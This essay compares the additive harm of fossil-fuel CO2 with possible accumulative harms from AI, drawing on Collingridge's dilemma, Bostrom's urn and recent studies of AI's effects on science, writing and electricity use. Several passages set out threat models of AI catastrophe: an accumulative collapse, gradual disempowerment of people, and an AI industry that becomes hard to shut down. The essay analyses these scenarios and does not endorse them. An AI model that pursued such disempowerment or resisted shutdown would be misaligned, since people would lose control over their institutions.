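He doesn't think appeals to people's better nature look promising. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of their yearly income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's people take it. He thinks an *X* below 1% might be enough to tempt half of them. If people became more altruistic, so that it took 2% to tempt them, this would prevent disaster only if the saving were between 1% and 2%.

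As a rough check, Rodemeier's delivery customers would pay about €16 to offset a tonne of CO2. An average American emits about 16 tonnes a year, so offsetting all of it at that rate would cost about €260, well under 1% of a typical American income. The comparison is loose, because those customers paid no more for offsetting a larger amount. Bostrom also allows that people may give up more to avoid doing harm than to do good.

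His most alarming remedy is a system in which everybody wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, and software watches for dangerous behaviour. He thinks warming would not require it, because emissions take time to reach dangerous levels, governments can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does not matter if a few polluters escape punishment. Global governance is harder to avoid, because some countries will leave the costly cuts to others unless something compels them to take part.

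Strong global control has dangers too, and Bostrom lists several without weighing them against the benefits. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival country left to show that another way was better. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that a "global security elite" would pursue its own interests in the name of humanity. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and close, from risks, which may be distant and uncertain, and warn that emergency measures spread much further when a risk is enough to justify them. This matters especially for additive harms, because CO2 stays in the air for centuries and a government could claim emergency powers for just as long.

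The ozone treaty shows that countries can sometimes solve a global problem without a world government, as Bostrom acknowledges in a note. But the United States had an unusually strong reason to cut CFCs even if other countries did not. Bostrom's best argument for building institutions early is that negotiations can take decades and a danger may not leave that much time. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, and CO2 emissions are still at a record high in 2026.

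In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the urn metaphor makes invention look random. He would rather map which technologies depend on which and mark the dangerous ones in advance. This might work well for bombs but would work less well for stoves, because their danger depends on how many people use them. The map would also need a forecast of use.

### Collingridge's dilemma

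People can act early against a danger only if they recognise it early. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they usually cannot. His "dilemma of control" is that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

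*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) gives the motor car as one of Collingridge's examples. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the lead. Today everybody can see the harms, but the car is hard to change because of what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which so many other things depend on a technology that changing it means changing them as well.

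He described a related trap in energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners who fear shortages forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The growth then seems to prove the planners right, and the alternatives, such as using less energy, look riskier than they are.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected cheaply. He favoured low fixed costs, short building times and many small units rather than a few huge ones, and he warned against relying on any single option.

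This advice does not account for additive harm that remains after people reverse the decision that caused it. Nuclear power, which Collingridge used as an example of inflexible technology, does badly by these standards. A coal stove does well because it is small and cheap, and a family can replace it in a day. But replacing the stove does not remove the CO2 it has already emitted.

Croy objects more generally that flexibility costs money, and nobody can tell whether it is worth the expense without some forecast of the mistakes, which may turn out to be trivial or rare. He also doubts that ignorance is ever as complete as Collingridge supposed, since people in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars. When little is known, he suggests developing several alternatives, at least some of them easy to correct.

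The history of fossil fuels supports Croy on this point, since knowledge of warming came gradually and some of it surprisingly early. The difficulty of changing course fits Collingridge's account much better. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies assumptions about time, knowledge and power behind the dilemma. The assumption about power is doubtful here because no one ever controlled the world's coal.

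### Seven questions

Several of the features that made CO2 dangerous were visible long before the damage, though nobody in 1938 could have foreseen a particular lost harvest in 2026. Those features suggest questions to ask about any technology, including AI.

1. **Is there a unit and a stock?** People can add up contributions that share a unit, as tonnes of CO2 do. If the contributions also collect somewhere, each new one joins everything that remains of the old ones.
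2. **How long does the stock last?** Soot falls out of the air within weeks, so the harm soon fades when people stop. Some CO2 stays for many thousands of years.
3. **How does harm rise with the total?** It may grow in proportion, speed up, slow down as it does for lead, or jump at a threshold. The answer is useful only with an estimate of how large the total could become.
4. **How long is the delay before harm shows?** During a long delay, use grows and people come to depend on the technology.
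5. **Who bears the harm?** Users who suffer from their own use have a reason to stop, while people in other countries or future generations have no say.
6. **Do a few actors control supply?** Governments could regulate a few dozen makers of CFCs much more easily than billions of people with fires and engines.
7. **Is there a substitute?** Without one, stopping means losing the benefit as well as the harm.

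Answers to all seven existed, in some form, at each of three dates.

| Question | 1938 | 1965 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit and stock | About 150 billion tons of CO2 added, three quarters still in the air, by Callendar's estimate | Keeling's measurements showed the rise directly | 426.8 parts per million in 2025, 53% above the 1750 level |
| How long it lasts | Millennia, if the ocean mixes slowly | A long time, because seawater resists taking up more | Centuries, and partly many thousands of years |
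| How harm rises | Slow warming, which would help crops | Perhaps marked changes in climate | Warming in proportion to the total, damage probably faster |
| Delay | No harm expected | Measurable effects perhaps by 2000 | Harm visible, with much still to come from past emissions |
| Who bears it | Nobody, and cold regions would gain | People everywhere, a generation later | Mostly people in hot, poor countries and people not yet born |
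| Few suppliers | No for coal, though a few firms dominated the oil trade | Much the same | Thousands of producers |
| Substitute | Hydropower, where rivers allowed | Hydropower and early nuclear power | Cheap for much electricity, dear for steel and aviation |

By 1938 the answers about the stock of carbon dioxide were already roughly right. According to *The Sky is Rising!*, Callendar assumed that the ocean takes between 2,000 and 5,000 years to turn over, and a modern estimate is about 1,000. He was closer to the truth than Revelle and Suess were two decades later.

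Callendar's large mistake was to assume constant emissions, so he predicted only 0.3°C of warming a century. Fossil emissions are now about nine times as high as he assumed. Multiplying his rate by nine gives 0.027°C a year, close to the 0.02°C that people's CO2 adds in 2026. This is a crude calculation, but Callendar could have done it in a minute if he had asked what would happen as more of the world burned as much fuel as Britain did.

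In 1938, that answer would have justified measuring CO2 in the air continuously, 20 years before Keeling began to do so, but it would not have justified banning coal, because warming seemed welcome and there was no general substitute.

By 1965 there was a case for doing more. *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee, forecast that the CO2 in the air would rise by 14–30% by 2000. The actual rise was 15.5%, according to the Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015), which describes the forecast as on target. That is a little generous, because 15.5% is near the bottom of a wide range. According to Weather Underground, the 1965 report also listed possible effects, including melting of the Antarctic ice cap and warmer seas.

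By the late 1960s scientists also recognised that tackling the problem could affect energy production and the car industry, according to *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970*. The 1965 report suggested special taxes on polluters, according to Climate Files' *1965 President’s Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, although its climate panel proposed no cut in fuel use. A small carbon tax and more research into alternatives would have cost little and suited what people knew, and roughly four fifths of the industrial CO2 emitted to date had yet to be released.

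### Approving one use at a time

Suppose a regulator had judged each coal power station separately by whether it would noticeably change the climate. A large station that emits 5 million tonnes of CO2 a year for 40 years releases 200 million tonnes, which warm the planet by about 0.00009°C, too little for any network of thermometers to detect. By this test, the regulator would have approved the station in 1938 and in 1965, and would approve it today even with far better science.

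People have released about 1,920 billion tonnes of industrial CO2, as much as 9,600 such stations would emit. The regulator would have approved every one, and together they would have warmed the world by about 0.86°C. Norwegian judges had this problem in mind when they required ministers to consider oil fields together.

Weighing each station's benefit against its share of the expected harm is a much better test. Coal power releases roughly a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so at $230 a tonne it does about $230 of damage for electricity that usually sells for less than $100 wholesale. A regulator applying this test today would refuse a new station wherever cleaner power could replace it. But a regulator applying it in 1938 would have approved every station, because the expected harm was then zero or less. The test helps only after somebody has asked how large total emissions may become and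 what they will do.

### The hindsight objection

The seven questions come from technologies that people study because they did damage. A list of warning signs drawn from fossil fuels would be worthless if harmless technologies shared the same signs. Most widely used technologies, such as spectacles and bicycles, have not proved disastrous. Bostrom describes the balls drawn so far as mostly white, or beneficial, and Croy's warning that mistakes may be trivial or rare applies to any policy of caution.

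The signs are not universal, however. A radio transmitter leaves no radio waves behind when somebody switches it off, so it has no stock. Glass piles up in landfills and lasts for thousands of years, yet it does little harm there. CFCs were also long-lived and piling up in 1973, when Lovelock and his colleagues saw no conceivable hazard in them. Anyone who relied on the first two questions would have worried about both glass and CFCs, but would have been right only about CFCs.

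An invented example shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose that 5 of 100 widely used technologies will do great additive harm, and that the questions flag 4 of them but also flag 19 of the 95 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| No alarm | 1 | 76 | 77 |

Only 17% of the alarms are correct, so banning all 23 technologies would sacrifice 19 good ones. Measuring the stock of all 23 and funding some research into substitutes would cost much less and catch four of the five disasters early. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject bans based on warning signs alone, but the case for cheap precautions remains strong. The objection also limits what can follow from Baum's argument about uncertainty. If ignorance is enough to raise an alarm, nearly every new technology will raise one, and people can afford only inexpensive responses.

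Hindsight can also make a technology look safer than it is. A 1930 list of technologies thought harmless to the climate would have included coal and the new refrigerant gases. Some technologies that look harmless today may not have had time to do visible damage. Nobody can tell from this which ones they are, so it is a reason to keep measuring but not to suspect any particular technology.

Some critics of precaution prefer "intelligent trial and error", as the encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma* calls it, with decentralised decisions and flexible designs. This works well when errors show up quickly. A badly designed bicycle throws its rider within a week, and the maker fixes it or loses customers. With CO2, more than a century passed between the first large-scale burning of fossil fuels and the first clear sign of error, and by then most of the world was burning them.

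## Studies of AI in use: do its harms add up in the same way?

Chatbots that can write and reason have been in general use only since late 2022, so people can still ask the seven questions about them early. Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that AI does harm much as fossil fuels do, through many small contributions, most of them made with decent motives. Far fewer researchers have measured such harm.

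### The argument that AI's harms accumulate

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" route to catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions from AI weaken institutions over the years until a further shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases. Most writing about AI catastrophe instead imagines one decisive event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people.

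Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have worn away trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can get into power grids through insecure household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then causes blackouts across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official sources riot, and governments too divided to cooperate drift into wars.

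In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the blackout is ruinous because distrust and unemployment came first. This makes it a compound case with a threshold at the end, and harm from CO2 does not build up that way. The last step is also a deliberate attack, so only the earlier steps could be well-meant.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and other harms from AI could together be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. He aims only to show that this is plausible enough to study.

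If he is right, researchers cannot divide the harm among its causes the way they divide warming among oil companies. Suppose that disinformation and cyberattacks would each do 1 unit of harm alone, but 10 units together. Removing either one would reduce the harm by 9, so their shares would add up to 18, although the total harm is 10. More hopefully, preventing just one of them would avoid nine tenths of the harm.

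Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process closer to ordinary driving and heating, since it needs no attack and no malicious machine. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because both need human labour to function. About 60% of American national income goes to pay for labour. A firm has good reason to replace staff with cheaper AI, and if it refuses, it may lose customers to firms that have done so. As more firms make this choice, income and influence shift from workers to the owners of machines. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

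The example of the 1,000 people fits this well. Each firm keeps the whole saving but bears only a small part of the lost influence, which is shared by everybody who works for a living. In the milder version, people stay rich but decide less and less. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. That would be a type-2b vulnerability in Bostrom's sense, though it would come about through hiring decisions. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

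This argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all work. Earlier machines replaced people only in particular tasks, and workers who are still needed for the other tasks can strike.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that worsens harm but leave out the feedback that would slow it, since people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. The early American turn away from spray cans gives this some support, but the record of the climate treaty shows the limits of resistance. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that gain from AI to use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as ExxonMobil did over the climate.

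In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many firms interacted, with nobody coordinating them, and wiped more than $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell use it in *TASRA* (2023) as an example of harm for which no single institution is mainly responsible. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards, unlike the damage from a century of CO2 emissions.

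### Repeated use by one person

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, consider what months of use might do to a single user. In their example, someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but together the replies may make other explanations harder to consider. Similarly, social media research found that users who received approval for expressing outrage went on to express more.

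Harm of this kind builds up over one person's own uses, as with cigarettes. The person harmed is also the one who could stop, if she noticed it. The harm from CO2, by contrast, falls mostly on strangers.

Li and colleagues say that their comparison identifies things to test and does not show that repeated use of AI is harmful. They cite two longer experiments. In one, by Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks with chatbots that tended to agree with their users left people less satisfied with their real social contacts. In the other, Fang and colleagues assigned people different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks and found that the kind made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have been lonelier to begin with. A third study found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

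Li and colleagues' strongest point is that developers usually check whether a single reply is acceptable, but a series of acceptable replies can still do harm. Coal power stations that were approved separately did harm in this way. Scientists know that the contributions of individual coal stations add up, but they are only beginning to find out whether those of chatbot replies do.

The works by Kasirzadeh, Bales, Kulveit and colleagues, and Li and colleagues offer arguments, scenarios and other people's findings, but no new measurements. Evidence on whether private gains from AI add up to a shared loss has to come from other sources.

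### Scientists who gain while science narrows

The largest study of this pattern is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* accepted. They trained a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, whether a natural science paper used AI, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. They ran it on 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 and found 310,957 that used AI, or 0.75%. Many of these used older statistical and image-recognition methods, not chatbots.

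Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI came to lead a project after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

To measure the effect on science, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how much of that space batches of papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less than the others, and they covered less in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI works best on topics with plenty of data, so scientists who use it crowd into those topics.

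The narrowing cannot be seen in any single paper. Later work that cited a given AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than work that cited other papers. A scientist could therefore check her own project, find it fruitful, and still be contributing to the narrowing.

The career figures probably overstate how much AI helps a scientist's career, since ambitious people with good laboratories are likely to adopt new tools early. AI users still had an advantage when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but the researchers accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

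The paper's abstract doesn't treat the 4.63% figure carefully enough. The figure compares AI papers with other papers, not today's science with what science would have been without AI. Adding AI papers to a collection doesn't remove any topic from it, and AI papers are less than 1% of the total. Science as a whole covers less ground only if the scientists who moved to data-rich topics would otherwise have studied something different, and nobody has measured how often that happens. According to *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), theory cannot settle AI's net effect on creativity, because AI makes it easier to search close to existing knowledge but may discourage people from searching further away.

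### Stories and essays that resemble one another

Experiments on writing can establish cause and effect, because researchers decide who gets AI. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some wrote alone, some could ask an AI model for one idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories without knowing who had received help.

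In Doshi and Hauser's study, judges rated stories by writers who could get up to five ideas from AI about 8% more novel than stories by people who wrote without it, and the weakest writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

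*Homogenizing effect of large language models on creative diversity* (Kibum Moon, Adam Green and Kostadin Kushlev, 2025) later found the same pattern in college admissions essays. It compared 2,200 essays, some written by people and others by the AI model GPT-4. Each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional AI essay, and the gap grew as the collection did. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how much a single AI-written text adds to the overall loss of diversity. However, the study compares people with AI working alone, and most students who use AI presumably edit what it gives them.

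In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) report an experiment with 118 people in India and the United States, some of whom wrote with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions helped both Indians and Americans write faster, but they also moved the Indians' writing towards American styles.

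It is less clear how much harm this sameness does. One more essay about perseverance bores an admissions officer a little. Readers may not mind if ten thousand stories are alike when each reader sees only five, and people have always copied popular plots. Sameness would matter more in science, where neglecting a topic can mean missing a cure. It also need not last the way CO2 does, because the next writer can still write something unusual without a chatbot.

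### Electricity

AI also does harm that literally adds up, because much of its electricity comes from coal and gas. Cooper Elsworth and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. At the average emissions of the world's power grids, that is about a tenth of a gram of CO2. Someone who sent 50 such prompts a day for a year would cause about 2 kilograms of emissions, less than burning one litre of petrol does. At $230 of damage per tonne, the harm would be about 45 cents.

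Even if a billion people did this, their prompts would use about 4.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The world's data centres used about 415 billion in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The rest goes to ordinary online services, training AI models, generating video, and AI agents that work on a task for hours. A user who adds up her own short text prompts will therefore conclude, correctly, that they hardly matter, but will learn little about AI's total electricity use.

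The agency expected data centres to use about 945 billion kilowatt-hours a year by 2030. It put the emissions from their electricity at about 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year, or roughly half a percent of the world's fossil emissions. The Netherlands emits about the same share, and the Dutch Supreme Court refused to call that share negligible.

Elsworth and colleagues reported that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Yet Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% higher than in 2019, according to Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They warn of rebound effects, in which cheaper computing leads people to use so much more of it that total energy use rises. They also cite a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that data centres' demand for power will roughly triple between 2023 and 2030, with AI accounting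 for about 70% of it.

AI may also reduce emissions, for example by running power grids and factories more efficiently. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, tried to count both effects. They added an AI industry to DICE, the model of the climate and the economy that Bressler also used. In their version, AI emits CO2 through its computers, speeds up economic growth, lowers the emissions needed to produce other things, and helps people adapt to warming. They assumed that applications of AI would save 3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035, midway between two published estimates.

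They then ran the model for two futures. In one, AI raises growth modestly, as earlier information technology did. In the other, it starts a new industrial revolution. Both assume that climate policy stays weak.

| In 2100, with weak climate policy | DICE without the AI industry | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in income per person | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
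| Emissions (billion tonnes of CO2) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Added by AI's computing | | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Added by a larger economy | | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Saved by AI's applications (the remainder) | | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Extra warming | | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

AI's emissions savings are large, but in both futures they are smaller than the emissions it adds. To offset those additions, AI would have to cut the whole economy's emissions per unit of output by about 28% in the modest future and 90% in the other.

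The largest additions depend on assumptions about a distant future. Ye and colleagues estimate that AI emitted about 220 million tonnes around 2020, including the manufacture of its equipment, and in the industrial-revolution case its computing emits 184 times as much by 2100. The starting point of 61.8 billion tonnes is also pessimistic, at over 40% more than people will release in 2026. If power stations become clean sooner than DICE assumes, most of the extra warming disappears. In the near term, AI could even save more than it emits. If industries adopted it widely, it could save 3 billion tonnes, about 14 times what its computing emitted in 2020, but nobody has yet measured savings on that scale.

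### Comparing AI with fossil fuels

For electricity, the comparison is exact. For AI's effects on work, writing and trust, it is much looser.

| | Fossil fuels | AI's effects on work, writing and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A tonne of CO2 | None that researchers agree on |
| Stock | CO2 in the air | Perhaps lost skills, lost trust and dependence on AI |
| How long it lasts | Centuries, and partly many thousands of years | Unknown, and probably different for each effect |
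| Delay before harm shows | More than a century | Weeks for some effects, perhaps decades for others |
| Substitute | Cheap for much electricity, dear for steel and aviation | Human labour and older software, often slower or dearer |
| Suppliers | Thousands of producers | A small number of leading developers |

AI most resembles fossil fuels in its incentives. The scientist, the short-story writer and the firm that replaces its staff all gain immediately, while any loss comes later and falls mostly on others. Critch and Russell add that oil companies have made their industry very hard to regulate or shut down, and they expect that an unchecked AI industry could do the same, but faster. People's dependence on AI would also make the industry harder to regulate or shut down, as dependence on oil did.

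The greatest difference from fossil fuels is that AI use has no common unit for adding up its harms. Regulators have tried using computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that a small model built into hospitals or courts may be more dangerous than a large one that few people rely on. Equal amounts of computing can therefore do very different amounts of harm, so nobody can work out one use's share by dividing the total harm, the way Broome and Nolt did for emissions.

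Jedlička notes that a handful of large American companies control much of the leading AI research, so governments could regulate them much as they regulated the makers of CFCs. But this concentration also means that a flaw in a widely used model spreads to everyone who builds on it. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a biased language model that carries the same bias into hiring, lending and the moderation of online posts. Employers with different prejudices might reject different people, but if they all use one model, the same applicants may be turned away everywhere.

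A leading developer therefore cannot use the driver's excuse that one contribution is too small to count. It can still say that a competitor would build the same system, which is often plausible when several companies are close behind one another. Having few suppliers helps regulators only as long as those suppliers keep control of their models. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no government can collect all the copies.

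Second Thoughts' 2023 blog post *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* adds differences in speed and cost. AI will probably change faster than the climate does, which leaves less time to respond. But making AI safer costs very little compared with rebuilding the world's energy supply. Clean power eventually became cheap enough to win customers who didn't care about the climate, but according to the post, safe AI will probably never have that advantage over unsafe AI.

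### The case for targeted limits

Some people answer that AI and fossil fuels are both largely good, and that each needs limits on its particular dangers rather than a general campaign against its use. AI already helps people write, and if it speeds up growth as much as Ye and colleagues consider possible, future people will be much richer.

The model supports this answer on climate. In the modest future, climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains under weak policy, but only 3.6% under the best carbon tax. In the other future, the tax reduces the share from a quarter to 1.1%. The tax also makes investing in AI more attractive, because a less damaged economy gives better returns. Limiting emissions therefore does much more good than limiting AI would, and it works without anyone judging which uses of AI are worthwhile.

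Heninger (2023), in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, likens AI safety researchers to environmentalists who accept fossil fuels and try to make them cleaner, by scrubbing coal smoke or building pipelines that leak less. He would like more people to resemble the advocates of solar and nuclear power, who want abundant energy without fossil fuels. For AI, that would mean working directly on problems like disease and energy instead of building a general intelligence to solve them.

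A related objection is that harmless uses of AI help fund dangerous ones. Somebody who buys AI-written fiction adds a little to the income of companies that are also building more powerful systems, as a motorist's petrol money helps pay for the next well. Economists can estimate this effect for oil, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, and much of the industry's money comes from investors betting on future sales. The effect of one subscription on the development of dangerous systems could be roughly proportional to its price or close to zero.

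Targeted limits can work only if someone can separate the dangerous part of a technology from the rest. This is easy with CO2, because each tonne emitted adds to the harm and a government can charge for it. With AI, the same model may write a bedtime story and help plan a cyberattack, so some limits have to apply to the developer before release. Others have to apply to uses, such as hiring, where many small decisions add up. For these, Kasirzadeh proposes separate bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. The bodies would need something to measure, and they might start by comparing thousands of pieces of work at once, since the researchers in the studies of science and writing found the change only that way.
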